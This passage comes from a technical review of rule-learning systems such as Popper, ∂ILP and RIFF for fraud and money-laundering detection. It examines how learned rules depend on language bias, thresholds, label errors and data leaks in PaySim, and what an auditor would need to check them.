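A rule can also fail by covering too few accounts. `suspicious(X) ← reported(X)` flags r but neither a nor b. Adding conditions can't make it cover more accounts, so Popper drops all its stricter versions, such as the one that adds `new(X)`. When the search reaches rules with three conditions, the target rule passes the test. Popper returns it because no shorter rule built from these predicates and variables passes.

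The number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of variables a rule may use. This is a serious problem for detecting money laundering, because a rule that follows money through five accounts needs at least five variables. Many candidates differ only in their variable names. For example, `paid(Y,X), paid(Z,Y)` and `paid(Z,X), paid(Y,Z)` both mean that X received money from somebody who had been paid by somebody else. Cropper and colleagues added constraints that remove many of these copies. An auditor loses nothing, since each discarded copy means the same as a rule that remains. On one task with up to nine variables per rule, Popper's candidate generation time fell from over an hour to 17 seconds. Across 449 tasks, total learning time fell significantly on 128 and rose on 12. The tasks came from puzzles, games, list processing and a film database, so the gain on payment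 data is unknown.

Two other papers from the same year also narrow the search. *Efficient rule induction by ignoring pointless rules* (2025) modifies Popper to skip rules with conditions that are redundant or don't help distinguish positive examples from negative ones. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) removes rules before Popper's search begins.

### A rival rule that names one account

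Another rule fits the four labelled accounts just as well:

`suspicious(X) ← paid(r,X), new(X)`

The rule that names r flags a and b, clears c and d, and is one condition shorter than the general rule. The two rules will later give different results. If the bank reports another customer, t, and t then pays a new account, only the general rule will flag that account. If r turns out to be innocent and the bank deletes `reported(r)`, the general rule will stop flagging accounts that r has paid, but the rule that names r will keep flagging them.

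The examples can't show which rule is better, because r is the only reported account in them, so the language bias determines the choice. Aleph may name an account in a rule if its mode declarations allow this. The pruning method of Cropper and colleagues assumes that rules contain only variables. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017), which introduced ∂ILP, also excludes names like r from the system's rules and describes the system as "doomed to generalise".

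The general version of the rule looks like evidence about reported senders, but the bank's data contain only one such sender. The designers decided that the rule would be general before the system had processed any payments.

### How current systems cope with wrong labels

A single mistake by investigators can change the rule in this example. If they had wrongly marked d as suspicious, the rule `suspicious(X) ← paid(Y,X), reported(Y)` would fit every label. If they had wrongly marked c as suspicious, `suspicious(X) ← new(X)` would fit every label. Both rules are shorter than the correct one, and neither looks wrong. If the investigators had mistakenly cleared a, no rule without names could fit the labels, because the facts about a and b match exactly. A system that must fit every example would then return nothing.

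Older systems largely leave users to deal with wrong labels. Wahlig (2021), in *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures*, explains that Progol, on which Aleph is based, has a parameter for how many negative examples a rule may cover, and that Aleph lets users define their own score. The original Popper had no tolerance for wrong labels, so one mislabelled account could make it permanently exclude a good rule. Wahlig's modified version draws weaker conclusions from failures and weighs a rule's accuracy against its length. It coped better with wrong labels but ran more slowly. Later variants of Popper can also learn from noisy data.

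The trade-off between accuracy and length comes from a principle called minimum description length, which favours the rules that give the shortest total description of the data, counting both the rules and their exceptions. A simple version adds the number of atoms in the rules, including the head, to the number of examples they get wrong. The table applies this score to the four accounts, and then to a larger file in which each account stands for 100 others like it.

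| Rule | Atoms | Errors, 4 accounts | Total | Errors, 400 accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rule | 0 | 2 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| `suspicious(X) ← new(X)` | 2 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 102 |
| the target rule | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

With four accounts, learning no rule gives the lowest total of rule size and errors. With 400, the target rule has by far the lowest total, and it would still have the lowest if investigators had mislabelled a few dozen accounts. But the same scoring makes rare kinds of fraud harder to learn. If the bank has only three known cases of some scheme, a four-atom rule to catch them adds more to the total than the three errors it prevents, so the system treats the cases as noise.

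One remedy is to penalize some mistakes more than others. FastLAS2, the ILP system used in *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP* (2026), attaches a penalty to each example. A bank could give a high penalty to frauds that a customer has confirmed and a low one to payments that nobody has investigated. At a penalty of two per missed case, the rule for the rare scheme would add four to the total that the system minimizes and remove six. Whoever sets the penalties therefore helps to decide which frauds get a rule, and the penalties don't appear in the rule either.

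### ∂ILP: weighting rules instead of choosing them

Aleph and Popper keep a rule or drop it. ∂ILP keeps all its candidates throughout training and gives each one a numerical weight.

Before training, the designers write templates that determine the candidate rules. A predicate's template sets how many variables its rules may use beyond those in the head and whether their bodies may contain predicates that the system invents. Every rule must have exactly two conditions in its body, and no predicate may have more than two arguments. The designers also set how many predicates the system may invent and the number of inference steps, T.

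The target rule has three conditions, so ∂ILP can't write it in one line. It needs an invented predicate, which gets a name like `pred1`:

`suspicious(X) ← new(X), pred1(X)`

`pred1(X) ← paid(Y,X), reported(Y)`

A suitable template for `pred1` allows one extra variable, Y, and no invented predicates in the body. From `paid`, `reported` and `new`, ∂ILP can form eight conditions about X and Y, which make 36 possible pairs. Six of the pairs don't contain X, so ∂ILP rejects them and keeps the other 30 as candidate rules. If the template for `suspicious` allows `pred1` but no extra variables, it produces ten candidate rules.

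Evans and Grefenstette let each predicate have two rules, because some concepts need alternatives, and they attach a weight W to each pair of rules. If `pred1` had two rules from the same template, the system would need 30 × 30 = 900 weights. A function called softmax turns the weights into probabilities that add up to one:

P(j,k) = exp(W(j,k)) / Σ exp(W(j′,k′))

Here j and k index the candidates for the first and second rule, and the sum runs over all pairs. Designers can also leave the second rule empty, as in the rest of this example.

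The system then applies all the candidates at once. Every possible fact gets a value between 0 and 1. Facts in the records start at 1, and everything else starts at 0. In each of the T steps, ∂ILP does the following:

1. For each rule, it multiplies the values of the two conditions. If several accounts could stand for Y, it takes the highest product.
2. For each pair of rules, it takes the higher of the two results.
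3. It averages the results over all the pairs, weighted by their probabilities.
4. It combines this average, v, with the fact's previous value, u, to get u + v − uv.

After T steps, the value of `suspicious(a)` is the predicted probability p that a is suspicious. T must be at least 2 here, because the system has to work out `pred1(a)` before using it.

Training compares the predictions with the labels through the cross-entropy loss:

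loss = −average of [λ log p + (1 − λ) log(1 − p)]

The label λ is 1 for a suspicious account and 0 for an innocent one, and confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Each step of the calculation is differentiable with respect to the weights, so gradient descent can adjust them to reduce the loss. A mislabelled account pulls the weights in the wrong direction but doesn't eliminate any rule. Evans and Grefenstette swapped 10 per cent of the labels in six small tasks, and the test error stayed at or near zero in five of them. Clear weights don't show that the labels were right, however. Evans and Grefenstette also point out that ∂ILP will learn a clear rule for odd numbers if somebody swaps every label in a task about even numbers.

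The result also depends on the random starting weights. In 200 runs per task, ∂ILP learned the family relation "uncle" correctly in 70 per cent of runs and a rule for multiples of three in only 10 per cent. Evans and Grefenstette suggest running the system many times and keeping the run with the lowest training loss. Because the method needs a lot of memory, they tested it only on small problems, and Wolfson and Acar could not train it on their full set of simulated payments.

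### What invented predicates do to readability

An analyst who sees `suspicious(X) ← new(X), pred1(X)` next to an alert can't tell what half of it means. She has to look up `pred1` and substitute its definition. In this case the definition is easy to put into words: X has received money from a reported account. But ∂ILP could just as well have found this version, if the templates allowed it:

`suspicious(X) ← paid(Y,X), pred1(Y,X)`

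`pred1(Y,X) ← reported(Y), new(X)`

It flags the same accounts, but `pred1` now describes a relation that no analyst would have a name for: one account is reported and another is new, whether or not they have ever dealt with each other.

Learning rules from real payment records takes more invented predicates than the toy example. A payment has a sender, a recipient, an amount and a time, but ∂ILP can't handle a predicate with four arguments, so designers have to split each payment into several facts, such as `sender(P,Y)` and `receiver(P,X)`. The target rule then needs four conditions, and therefore at least two invented predicates.

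The printed rules can also be longer than necessary. In one of Wolfson and Acar's experiments, ∂ILP printed three rules with two invented predicates, but substituting the definitions left only two conditions, a transfer and an external destination. In another, on artificial data, the target predicate and `pred1` each depended on the other. Read literally, those rules can never flag anything, because neither predicate can become true before the other. Wolfson and Acar blocked such loops for the target predicate but suspect that they can still occur elsewhere.

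Invented predicates can help, though. Metagol, another ILP system, needs four rules to define "grandparent" from facts about mothers and fathers, one for each combination. With an invented predicate it needs only three, and Cropper and Dumančić note that the new predicate corresponds to "parent". A bank could rename such a predicate to make its rules easier to read. An auditor should still check the definition, since the new name is only an interpretation.

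### From weights to one printed rule

∂ILP ends training with a probability for every candidate rule. Evans and Grefenstette produce a readable program by printing the rules whose probability exceeds 0.1, a cut-off they call arbitrary. On tasks without label errors, the probability normally settled on a single candidate, so printing it lost nothing. Payment data contain many label errors, which can leave the probability spread over several candidates.

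Suppose training leaves these probabilities:

| Candidate rule | Probability | Printed |
|---|---|---|
| `suspicious(X) ← new(X), pred1(X)` | 0.91 | yes |
| `suspicious(X) ← new(X)` | 0.09 | no |
| `pred1(X) ← paid(Y,X), reported(Y)` | 0.91 | yes |
| `pred1(X) ← paid(Y,X)` | 0.09 | no |

(The single conditions stand for the same condition written twice, since ∂ILP always uses two.)

The printed rules don't flag c, which received money only from s. The weighted model gives c a score of 0.25 after two inference steps, 0.43 after three and 0.76 after five. The score rises because the unprinted rules contribute a little at every inference step, and step 4 of the calculation sums these contributions. Wolfson and Acar used five inference steps on the simulated payments. If a bank used that setting and raised alerts at scores above 0.5, it would flag an account like c, but no printed rule would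 explain the alert.

The bank can avoid the problem by running the printed rules instead of the weights, as Wolfson and Acar did. It then has to test the printed rules separately, because the weighted model's accuracy figures don't apply to them.

### Turning amounts and dates into predicates

The predicate `new` in the example depends on a threshold that somebody had to choose, such as 30 days. With a threshold of 90 days, d might also have counted as new, and then no rule could have distinguished it from a and b. Most rules about payments depend on thresholds like this, including any rule about large amounts or about money that leaves an account soon after it arrives.

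Either the people who prepare the data or another model can choose the threshold. Before training ∂ILP, Wolfson and Acar converted their numerical columns into true-or-false ones, using thresholds from a decision tree and from Deep Symbolic Classification, a method that learns formulas. ∂ILP can't express "not", so they also added negated columns. One resulting condition was `NOT{oldbalanceDest > -0.007}`. Like their threshold for amounts, this one applies to rescaled data, so −0.007 means slightly below the average balance, not an overdraft. A bank that presented this rule as the work of ∂ILP alone would omit the model that chose the threshold.

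Some ILP systems choose thresholds themselves. TILDE can test whether an amount is below some value at each branch of its tree. Systems that build a bottom clause have more trouble because, as Upreti and Belle (2025) point out in *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming*, they can use only the numbers in the one example they start from. Suppose a received €900, b received €950, and no innocent account received more than €400. If the system starts from a, it can learn "at least €900", which covers both a and b. If it starts from b, it can only learn "at least €950", which misses a. Any threshold between €400 and €900 would separate these accounts equally well, but the printed rule shows only one number, which makes it look exact.

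Aleph has an extension called lazy evaluation, which chooses a number only after trying part of the rule on the examples. However, it sets each number separately, so it can't fit a lower and an upper limit to the same amount together, which a rule for cash deposits just below the $10,000 reporting limit needs.

Newer systems use an arithmetic solver to choose the numbers in their rules. NumSynth's solver looks for values that suit all the examples at once. Upreti and Belle combined an ILP system, PyGol, with the solver Z3. PyGol generates rules with blanks for the numbers, and Z3 fills in the values that best separate the examples. On a simple task with a lower and an upper limit, NumSynth scored 100 per cent and PyGol with Z3 scored 91 per cent. On two harder tasks with several limits, NumSynth ran out of time, while PyGol with Z3 scored 78 and 81 per cent. Fitting the numbers helped most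 in tasks about influence spreading through a network, which somewhat resemble tracing money between accounts. In one of these tasks, accuracy rose from 48 to 83 per cent. All the data were synthetic, and Upreti and Belle call their system a highly limited exploration.

Their method is also sensitive to labelling errors, which would matter to a bank. Z3 must find values that cover every positive example, though it may also cover some negative ones. If investigators mistakenly marked a €5 payment as fraud, Z3 would have to lower the threshold to include it. Upreti and Belle also warn that exact thresholds can overfit the training data. Another system, NumLog, learns ranges instead, which look less precise than a single cut-off.

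A system can even create the predicates itself. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) presents NeurRL, which cuts a sequence of numbers into short pieces and groups pieces with similar shapes. Its rules refer to these groups by number, for example "pattern 2 occurs in region 1". On heartbeat recordings, one rule described an early fall followed by a rise, but a reader could see this only by looking at the matching pieces of the recording. The same method could describe how an account's balance changes over time, but an analyst would need a chart as well as the rule. To convert the network's weights into rules, Gao and colleagues try several cut-offs and keep the rules with high precision. They measured precision on the test data, so it may overstate how well the chosen rules would do on new recordings. The printed rules were on average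 less accurate than the network.

### What is missing from a printed rule

An outsider who wants to check how a bank arrived at a rule needs records that the rule doesn't contain.

| Missing from the rule | Record that would supply it |
|---|---|
| Thresholds | The definition, unit and scaling of each predicate, and who or what chose the cut-off |
| Language bias | The templates or mode declarations, including whether a rule could name an account |
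| Discarded rivals | Other rules or training runs that scored as well or nearly as well |
| Label errors | Where the labels came from, and which labelled accounts the rule gets wrong |
| Rounded weights | The trained weights, the number of inference steps and the cut-off for printing |

If the printed rule itself raises the alerts, the bank can truthfully say that it flagged b because b is new and received money from a reported account. Most of the missing records bear instead on whether the bank was right to adopt the rule. If b's owner asked why new accounts with such a payment are suspicious, the accurate answer in this example would be that investigators had judged two such accounts suspicious, both paid by the same sender.

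## Tests of learned rules on fraud and money-laundering data

In the most direct test of ILP on fraud, ∂ILP learned a two-condition rule that catches about half the fraud in a simulated set of payments and almost never flags a genuine one. But an ordinary decision tree caught more fraud, and the rule probably worked largely because of a flaw in the simulated data. Rule learners outside ILP have beaten hand-written rules on real payments, but they still perform worse than classifiers. In all these tests, the decisions come directly from the rules, so a bank could truthfully cite the rules as its reasons, though it would still need to know whether they were good reasons.

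### What ∂ILP learned from PaySim

PaySim simulates a mobile-money service in an African country, using statistics from a month of the service's real records. The public dataset contains about 6.3 million payments, 0.13 per cent of them fraudulent. According to the dataset's Kaggle page, *Synthetic Financial Datasets For Fraud Detection*, the simulated criminals take over customers' accounts, transfer the money to another account and then withdraw it. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) counts 4,097 fraudulent transfers and 4,116 fraudulent cash-outs (PaySim's term for withdrawals). The other types of payment contain no fraud.

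Wolfson and Acar set aside 15 per cent of the payments for testing. Memory limits kept them from training ∂ILP on all the rest, so they used samples of either 200 payments, half of them fraudulent, or 1,010 payments, ten of them fraudulent. As in the previous section, a decision tree or Deep Symbolic Classification supplied the thresholds. Training took from about three minutes to half an hour on a laptop.

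Most runs ended with the same rule, which flags transfers to external destinations. The table compares this rule with other methods on the test payments. Recall is the share of frauds that a method flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both precision and recall are high.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∂ILP: transfer, external destination | 0.973 | 0.501 | 0.662 |
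| ∂ILP: large amount, external destination | 1.000 | 0.176 | 0.299 |
| Deep Symbolic Classification, printed rule | 0.984 | 0.501 | 0.664 |
| Decision tree | 0.971 | 0.665 | 0.789 |
| XGBoost, as reported in earlier work | 0.879 | 0.806 | 0.841 |

At these rates, the transfer rule would raise about 665 alerts in a million PaySim payments, about 18 of them false. Its first condition limits it to transfers, so it catches no fraudulent cash-outs. Transfers make up 49.9 per cent of the frauds, so given its recall, the rule must catch practically every fraudulent transfer. A live system might lose less money than this recall suggests, because the thief has to transfer the money before withdrawing it, so blocking the transfer should also prevent the withdrawal.

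The rule in the second row came from a sample of 200 payments with thresholds from the decision tree. Every alert it raised on the test payments was right, but it missed more than four-fifths of the fraud. Nothing in this rule, which is about large amounts, shows that ∂ILP could have done better. With the same columns, ∂ILP found the transfer rule when Wolfson and Acar gave it the sample of 1,010 payments, and it also found that rule in the 200 payments once they had added negated columns.

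The comparison with the other methods isn't quite fair to ∂ILP, because memory limited it to learning from at most 1,010 payments, while the decision tree had no such limit. Wolfson and Acar say it is unclear how ∂ILP would perform with more data. They also concede that it couldn't outperform the methods that supplied its thresholds. Their main claim for it is that its rule is shorter than the tree. Allowing ∂ILP up to eight invented predicates made no difference to the results.

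XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees as LightGBM does, has since scored higher still on PaySim. *ECSEL* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.899 for XGBoost, 0.885 for a random forest (another collection of trees), and 0.791 for its own method, which learns a single formula. A bank that insisted on a model short enough to read would therefore lose about a tenth of XGBoost's F1 score on PaySim with the best formula, and about a quarter with the ∂ILP rule.

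### A formula and the rule printed from it

The Deep Symbolic Classification rule deserves a closer look, because its two reported scores don't match. Visbeek, Acar and den Hengst (2023), in *Explainable Fraud Detection with Deep Symbolic Classification*, trained a neural network to propose formulas and rewarded it for those with a high F1. The best was

f = √(externalDest + cashOut) × (amount − maxDest7 + transfer)

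Here maxDest7 is the largest of the recipient's last seven payments, including the current one, and the type and destination terms are 1 or 0. The system converts f to a value between 0 and 1 and flags the payment if that value is at least 0.7, which happens when f is at least about 0.85. Visbeek and colleagues then rewrote the formula as a rule that flags a payment if it is a transfer, its destination is external, and amount − maxDest7 is above −0.15.

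They report a recall of 0.67. Wolfson and Acar got 0.501 when they ran the printed rule, and suggest that the two teams may have split the data differently. A different random split is extremely unlikely to explain the gap. The rule flags only transfers, which make up half the frauds in the data, so a recall of 0.67 would require a test set in which at least two-thirds of the frauds were transfers.

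A more likely explanation is that the formula and the rule are not equivalent. For a cash-out to an ordinary account, the formula reduces to amount − maxDest7. In unscaled currency, this can never be positive, because the maximum includes the current payment. But the team apparently rescaled each column by its own average and spread, and it added noise to the columns about past payments. A very large cash-out could then push the formula above 0.85, and the system would flag it even though it doesn't satisfy the printed rule. Visbeek and colleagues noticed that their rule misses cash-out fraud and thought more training might help.

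If this is right, the recall of 0.67 is for the formula, not for the easier-to-read rule. If a bank screened transactions with the formula but gave its analysts the rule, the rule would be a surrogate explanation, and it would leave perhaps a quarter of the frauds the bank caught unexplained.

Lumadjeng and colleagues raise another objection to the formula. Visbeek and colleagues computed the columns about past payments from the whole month before splitting the data, so a payment's features could contain information from later payments. The noise was meant to limit this leak. Neither condition of the ∂ILP rule refers to past payments, so the rule avoids this problem, but its second condition has a different leak.

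### What "external destination" detects

The external-destination flag depends on the recipient's balance. Kaggle warns that PaySim cancels the transactions it detects as fraud, so researchers "must not" use any of the four balance columns to detect fraud. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) also warns that models may exploit these columns as shortcuts.

The rule may be picking out transfers that the simulator has already cancelled as fraud. When a transfer to an empty account is cancelled, the recipient's balance stays at zero and the flag is set. The balance can't be zero after a genuine transfer arrives, unless the data omit the balance. A bank couldn't use this shortcut on a live payment, because nobody has cancelled the payment yet.

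*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* found a much stronger leak in the sender's balances than in the recipient's. In 99.45 per cent of frauds, but only 21.3 per cent of genuine payments, the sender's balance before the payment, minus the amount, equalled the balance afterwards to within one unit of currency. The paper found no such near-certain pattern in the recipient's balances and kept them. But it also reports a fraud rate of just 0.77 per cent among transfers, whereas in Wolfson and Acar's test 97 per cent of transfers with the external-destination flag were fraudulent. Genuine payments to merchants also show zero balances, so the pattern in the recipient's balances may be hard to see until one looks at transfers alone.

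The papers also differ on what the flag means. Visbeek and colleagues think it marks accounts at other banks, while Wolfson and Acar think it marks merchants. Lumadjeng and colleagues give both interpretations in different places. A senior fraud expert at a large international bank told Visbeek and colleagues that the condition made sense because money is harder to recover once it has reached another bank. That is a good reason to worry about external transfers, but it may be unrelated to why the condition works in PaySim.

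The ∂ILP rule is short, an auditor can re-run it, and the rule itself produced the alerts in the test. It would still fail an audit when the auditor tried to trace its conditions to evidence. Because the rule has only two conditions, the auditor could easily see which column to question. XGBoost and the *ECSEL* formula may well exploit the same sort of leak, since they could use the sender's balances, and the problem would be much harder to find in XGBoost.

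### Missing conditions and circular rules

The correct rule for PaySim is unknown, so Wolfson and Acar also tested ∂ILP on an artificial problem with a known answer. They generated 100 rows with four random true-or-false columns, A, B, C and D, and made the target true only when all four were true, which happened in seven rows. They allowed ∂ILP two invented predicates and varied the number of inference steps.

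| Inference steps | Conditions in the printed rule | False alerts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, C, D | 4 | 94 seconds |
| 3 | B, C, D | 6 | 156 seconds |
| 5 | A, B, C, D | 0 | 309 seconds |

(The numbers of false alerts follow from the precision figures.)

The first two rules each leave out a different necessary condition, and neither looks incomplete. A bank that had trained the system with two steps would have told customers that B was irrelevant, and with three steps it would have told them that A was. Wolfson and Acar treat the number of steps as a setting to tune, which works when the right answer is known or the scores are perfect. With noisy fraud data, a rule that raises some false alerts might be missing a condition, or it might be the best rule available.

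Too few steps may not be the whole explanation. If its templates allowed it, ∂ILP could in principle reach the full answer in two steps by putting A and B in one invented predicate and C and D in the other. Its results also vary with the random starting weights, so some of the difference between the rows could be due to chance. Wolfson and Acar print one rule for each setting and don't say how often each recurred.

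With ten steps, ∂ILP printed the circular rule mentioned in the previous section, in which the target depends on `pred1` and `pred1` depends on the target. Wolfson and Acar wrongly paraphrase it as a rule about A, B, D and the target itself. A and D occur only in the definition of `pred2`, which neither of the other rules uses. They designed the experiment and still misread three printed lines, so a busy analyst could too. After Wolfson and Acar banned this type of loop, ∂ILP produced the correct rule with ten steps.

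### Rules about relations between customers

PaySim is a poor test of ILP's main strength, which is learning rules about how accounts are connected. Only 0.15 per cent of PaySim's senders make more than one payment, and Wolfson and Acar described each payment by its own properties. The learned rule therefore uses only those properties, and a decision tree could have expressed it.

They tested relational rules on two tiny artificial datasets. In the first, every transaction was fraudulent, and the task was to work out which customers belonged to the same fraudulent group. From four facts and nine positive examples, ∂ILP learned two rules in 16 minutes on a Dutch national supercomputer:

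`fraudsters(X,Y) ← fraud(X,Y)`

`fraudsters(X,Y) ← fraud(Z,Y), fraudsters(Z,X)`

The first rule connects two customers if one sent the other a fraudulent payment. The second connects them if somebody who sent a fraudulent payment to one is already connected to the other. The second rule is recursive, meaning that it builds on its own conclusions, so it can cover a group of any size. A decision tree can't do this because it would need a separate column for each possible length of connection.

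The test was easy, though. Wolfson and Acar mention no negative examples, and without any, a rule connecting every customer with every other would have fitted just as well. The predicate's name is also misleading. When criminals take over an account, as in PaySim, the sender of the fraudulent payment is the victim, and these rules would label the victim a fraudster.

The second dataset concerned a "chain of fraud", in which a customer receives a fraudulent payment and then pays somebody else. ∂ILP had 36 facts, 5 positive examples and 21 negative ones, and after 23 minutes it learned:

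`fraud_chain(X,Y) ← fraud(Z,X), transaction(X,Y)`

The printed rule isn't recursive, although Wolfson and Acar present this test as one of recursive learning. It follows the money through only one payment. To follow it further, ∂ILP would have needed a second rule, such as `fraud_chain(X,Y) ← fraud_chain(Z,X), transaction(X,Y)`. The rule also has no time condition, so it would flag a payment that X made before the fraudulent money arrived. In Wolfson and Acar's example, the flagged payment is listed before the fraudulent one, though the list gives no dates.

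The labels came from the same definition that ∂ILP then recovered. The test therefore shows that ∂ILP can assemble a relation from its parts, but not that it can discover a laundering pattern nobody had thought of. It also assumes that the bank already knows which transactions are fraudulent, perhaps from a better classifier. The relational rule would then repeat that classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flagged a payment to Bob, the rule would flag every payment Bob made afterwards, and an auditor who traced the alert back would reach a classifier score that nobody could explain.

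Other researchers give classifiers relational information as computed features. In *BlazingAML* (2026), experts describe the stages of a laundering pattern, and software counts how often each payment takes part in such a pattern. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) computes features from the network of payments and passes them to a supervised model. If one such feature recorded whether the sender has received a fraudulent payment, a decision tree could learn the chain rule as a single condition.

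With ILP, nobody has to design that column, and an investigator can see from the finished rule which accounts and payments to look up. Recursion would also help with chains of unknown length. These are sensible reasons to try ILP on laundering, but the evidence for them consists of two datasets with fewer than 80 facts and examples in total.

### Feedzai's rules with a limit on false alarms

Rule learners outside ILP have had much more realistic tests. *RIFF*, by Martins, Bravo and colleagues, describes a method from Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. The method trains a decision tree and turns each path from the root to a leaf into a candidate rule. It then repeatedly picks the candidate with the highest precision on the payments that no chosen rule covers yet, until the false-positive rate, the share of genuine payments that the rules flag, reaches a set limit.

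Martins and colleagues set the limit at 1 per cent. They tested RIFF on a million synthetic bank-account applications and on 3.5 million real transactions from an undisclosed source, of which 7 per cent were fraudulent. CART and FIGS are existing methods for growing decision trees, and FIGU is the team's modification of FIGS.

| Method | Recall, synthetic accounts | Recall, real transactions | Rules, real transactions |
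|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 25.2% | 53.1% | – |
| Hand-tuned rules | – | 15.8% | 13 |
| CART | 16.0% | 31.5% | – |
| CART + RIFF | 18.4% | 36.2% | 17.8 |
| FIGS | 21.0% | 39.4% | – |
| FIGS + RIFF | 15.8% | 31.1% | 9.2 |
| FIGU + RIFF | 15.5% | 38.2% | 3.4 |

(The figures for trees and learned rules are averages over five runs.)

On the real transactions, three or four learned rules caught more than twice as much fraud as 13 rules tuned by data scientists, with the same share of false alarms. This is the best evidence that a bank could replace hand-written rules with learned ones that are just as easy to read. LightGBM caught considerably more fraud than the learned rules. RIFF made the FIGS trees worse on both datasets, so the claim that it maintains or improves the original models is true for only some of them.

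Under the 1 per cent false-positive limit, the share of alerts that are real frauds depends heavily on the fraud rate. Among 10,000 of the real transactions, about 700 would be fraudulent, and the shortest rule set would catch 267 of them and raise 93 false alerts. At PaySim's fraud rate and with the same recall, it would catch five frauds and raise 100 false alerts. Scores from different datasets therefore can't show whether RIFF or ∂ILP is the better method, and nobody seems to have run both on the same payments.

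To compare different RIFF rule sets at exactly 1 per cent, Martins and colleagues apply the last rule to only a random share of payments. Two identical payments could then receive different decisions, which would trouble an auditor. The bank could reproduce a decision only if it had recorded the random draw, and a customer could fairly ask why her payment was treated differently from an identical one. A live system could avoid this by leaving out the last rule.

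### A bank that put learned rules into service

Vorobyev and Krivitskaya (2022), in *Reducing false positives in bank anti-fraud systems based on rule induction*, report on learned rules in a working fraud system. They used more than 20 million card records from a large Eastern European bank, all from February 2021. They broke the bank's hand-written rules into their component conditions, trained decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting on these conditions, and extracted about 800 new rules. They then removed conditions one at a time to see which mattered.

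Some of the new rules catch fraud that the existing system misses, and others release payments that it would wrongly stop. The releasing rules also need explaining, because a bank may have to tell a defrauded customer why it let a payment through. The bank checks its rules in order of priority and stops checking once a releasing rule applies, so the record has to show which rule applied first.

On test data, the average rule had a precision of 49 per cent and a recall of 0.6 per cent, but precision in the live system was about 10 per cent. Vorobyev and Krivitskaya attribute the drop to differences between the two settings, such as the order of the rules and how they interact. Their sampling may also have contributed. The data included the genuine payments that the existing system had wrongly stopped, but it included other genuine payments only from the first minute of each hour. Unless the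 49 per cent figure was adjusted for this, it understates how often a new rule would flag payments that the system had rightly let through. Vorobyev and Krivitskaya still judged the rules useful to the business, because a false alarm costs the bank about €1.50 in contacting the customer and a missed fraud can cost much more.

(Their "false positive rate" is roughly the share of alerts that are wrong. By that definition the live rules had a rate of about 90 per cent, which isn't comparable with RIFF's 1 per cent.)

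The conditions in a rule can also be opaque. The bank's rules use risk scores from machine-learned models, such as a score for how reliable a merchant is, and the new rules recombine the same conditions. A rule such as "flag the payment if the merchant's risk score is above 0.8 and the customer has never paid this merchant" is easy to read and does determine the decision. But it doesn't explain why the merchant has that score, which the customer will naturally ask.

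### The Logic Learning Machine on laundering data

*Integrating Machine Learning and Rule-Based Systems for Fraud Detection* (Giribone, Mantero and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a commercial rule learner, the Logic Learning Machine, on money laundering. The data were 9.5 million synthetic transactions, mostly British, of which about 0.1 per cent were suspicious. Three of the four authors work for Rulex, whose platform includes the Logic Learning Machine.

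The Logic Learning Machine alone reached an AUC of 0.773, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen laundering transaction receives a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. It reached 0.841 when it also received the outputs of hand-written rules, many of which concerned an account's recent history. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached 0.828 with the same inputs, and a decision tree reached 0.677. Adding human knowledge about what to look for thus improved the score more than choosing the Logic Learning Machine over logistic regression.

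Giribone and colleagues set no limit on false positives, which makes the study's practical value hard to judge. They prefer to measure performance by Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, and the best version of their method scored 0.575. A system that caught 80 per cent of laundering and flagged 22.5 per cent of normal transactions would get the same score, and would raise about two million false alerts over the whole dataset. Logistic regression scored only 0.006 on J despite its good AUC, but Giribone and colleagues adjusted the cut-off for their own method and do not report doing so for the others.

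The best version contained 243 rules. One of them flags cash deposits above 2,564.305, a threshold more precise than the data can support. Each rule has a weight that rises with the share of its class it covers and falls with its errors. The system compares the total weight of the matching laundering rules with that of the matching rules for normal transactions, so a transaction can match a laundering rule and still pass. If enough of the most reliable hand-written rules apply, they override the result.

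An analyst who saw only the strongest matching rule would have an incomplete reason for the alert, and perhaps a misleading one if an override had caused the alert. A full explanation would list every matching rule for and against the alert, with the weights, the cut-off and any override. The bank could produce this list because all the parts are readable, but it would be much longer than a single rule.

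Giribone and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator built its suspicious transactions from 17 known laundering patterns, so a model may learn to recognise those patterns and miss new ones. The same caution applies to PaySim, where every fraud follows the same pattern.

### How quickly rules go out of date

Criminals change their methods, partly in response to the rules that catch them. Tests on PaySim can't measure how well a learned rule keeps working as methods change, because the dataset covers a single month and its simulated criminals don't adapt. Wolfson and Acar also split it by recipient rather than by date. Martins and colleagues trained on earlier data and tested on later data for both of their fraud datasets, which is a better test, but they don't report how performance changed with time since training.

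The most practical evidence comes from the Eastern European bank, where Vorobyev and Krivitskaya retrained their models every two weeks for half a year and added a few of the best new rules each time. They say regular updating is necessary because fraud patterns keep changing, and that some schemes last only a short time. The rules performed worse as soon as they were used in the live system, so the fall in precision from 49 to 10 per cent doesn't measure how much they worsened as fraud patterns changed.

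Retraining can't be immediate, because customers take time to notice and report fraud. At this bank, most verdicts on whether a given day's payments were fraudulent arrived within about two weeks. A rule that had stopped working could therefore keep flagging honest customers for about two weeks before its measured precision dropped. The bank still relies on its fraud analysts partly because they can edit a rule by hand within hours. This gives readable rules a clear advantage over a classifier, which nobody can edit this way.

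Old rules also pile up, and Giribone and colleagues describe two systems that deal with this. RUDOLF suggests ways to widen or narrow existing rules, and an expert accepts, changes or rejects each suggestion. It performed better than a version that made the changes without expert review. ARMS switches off rules and changes their priorities. It removed almost half the rules in one dataset and about 80 per cent in another without reducing overall performance. Many of those rules had presumably been given as reasons for alerts while contributing little to catching fraud.

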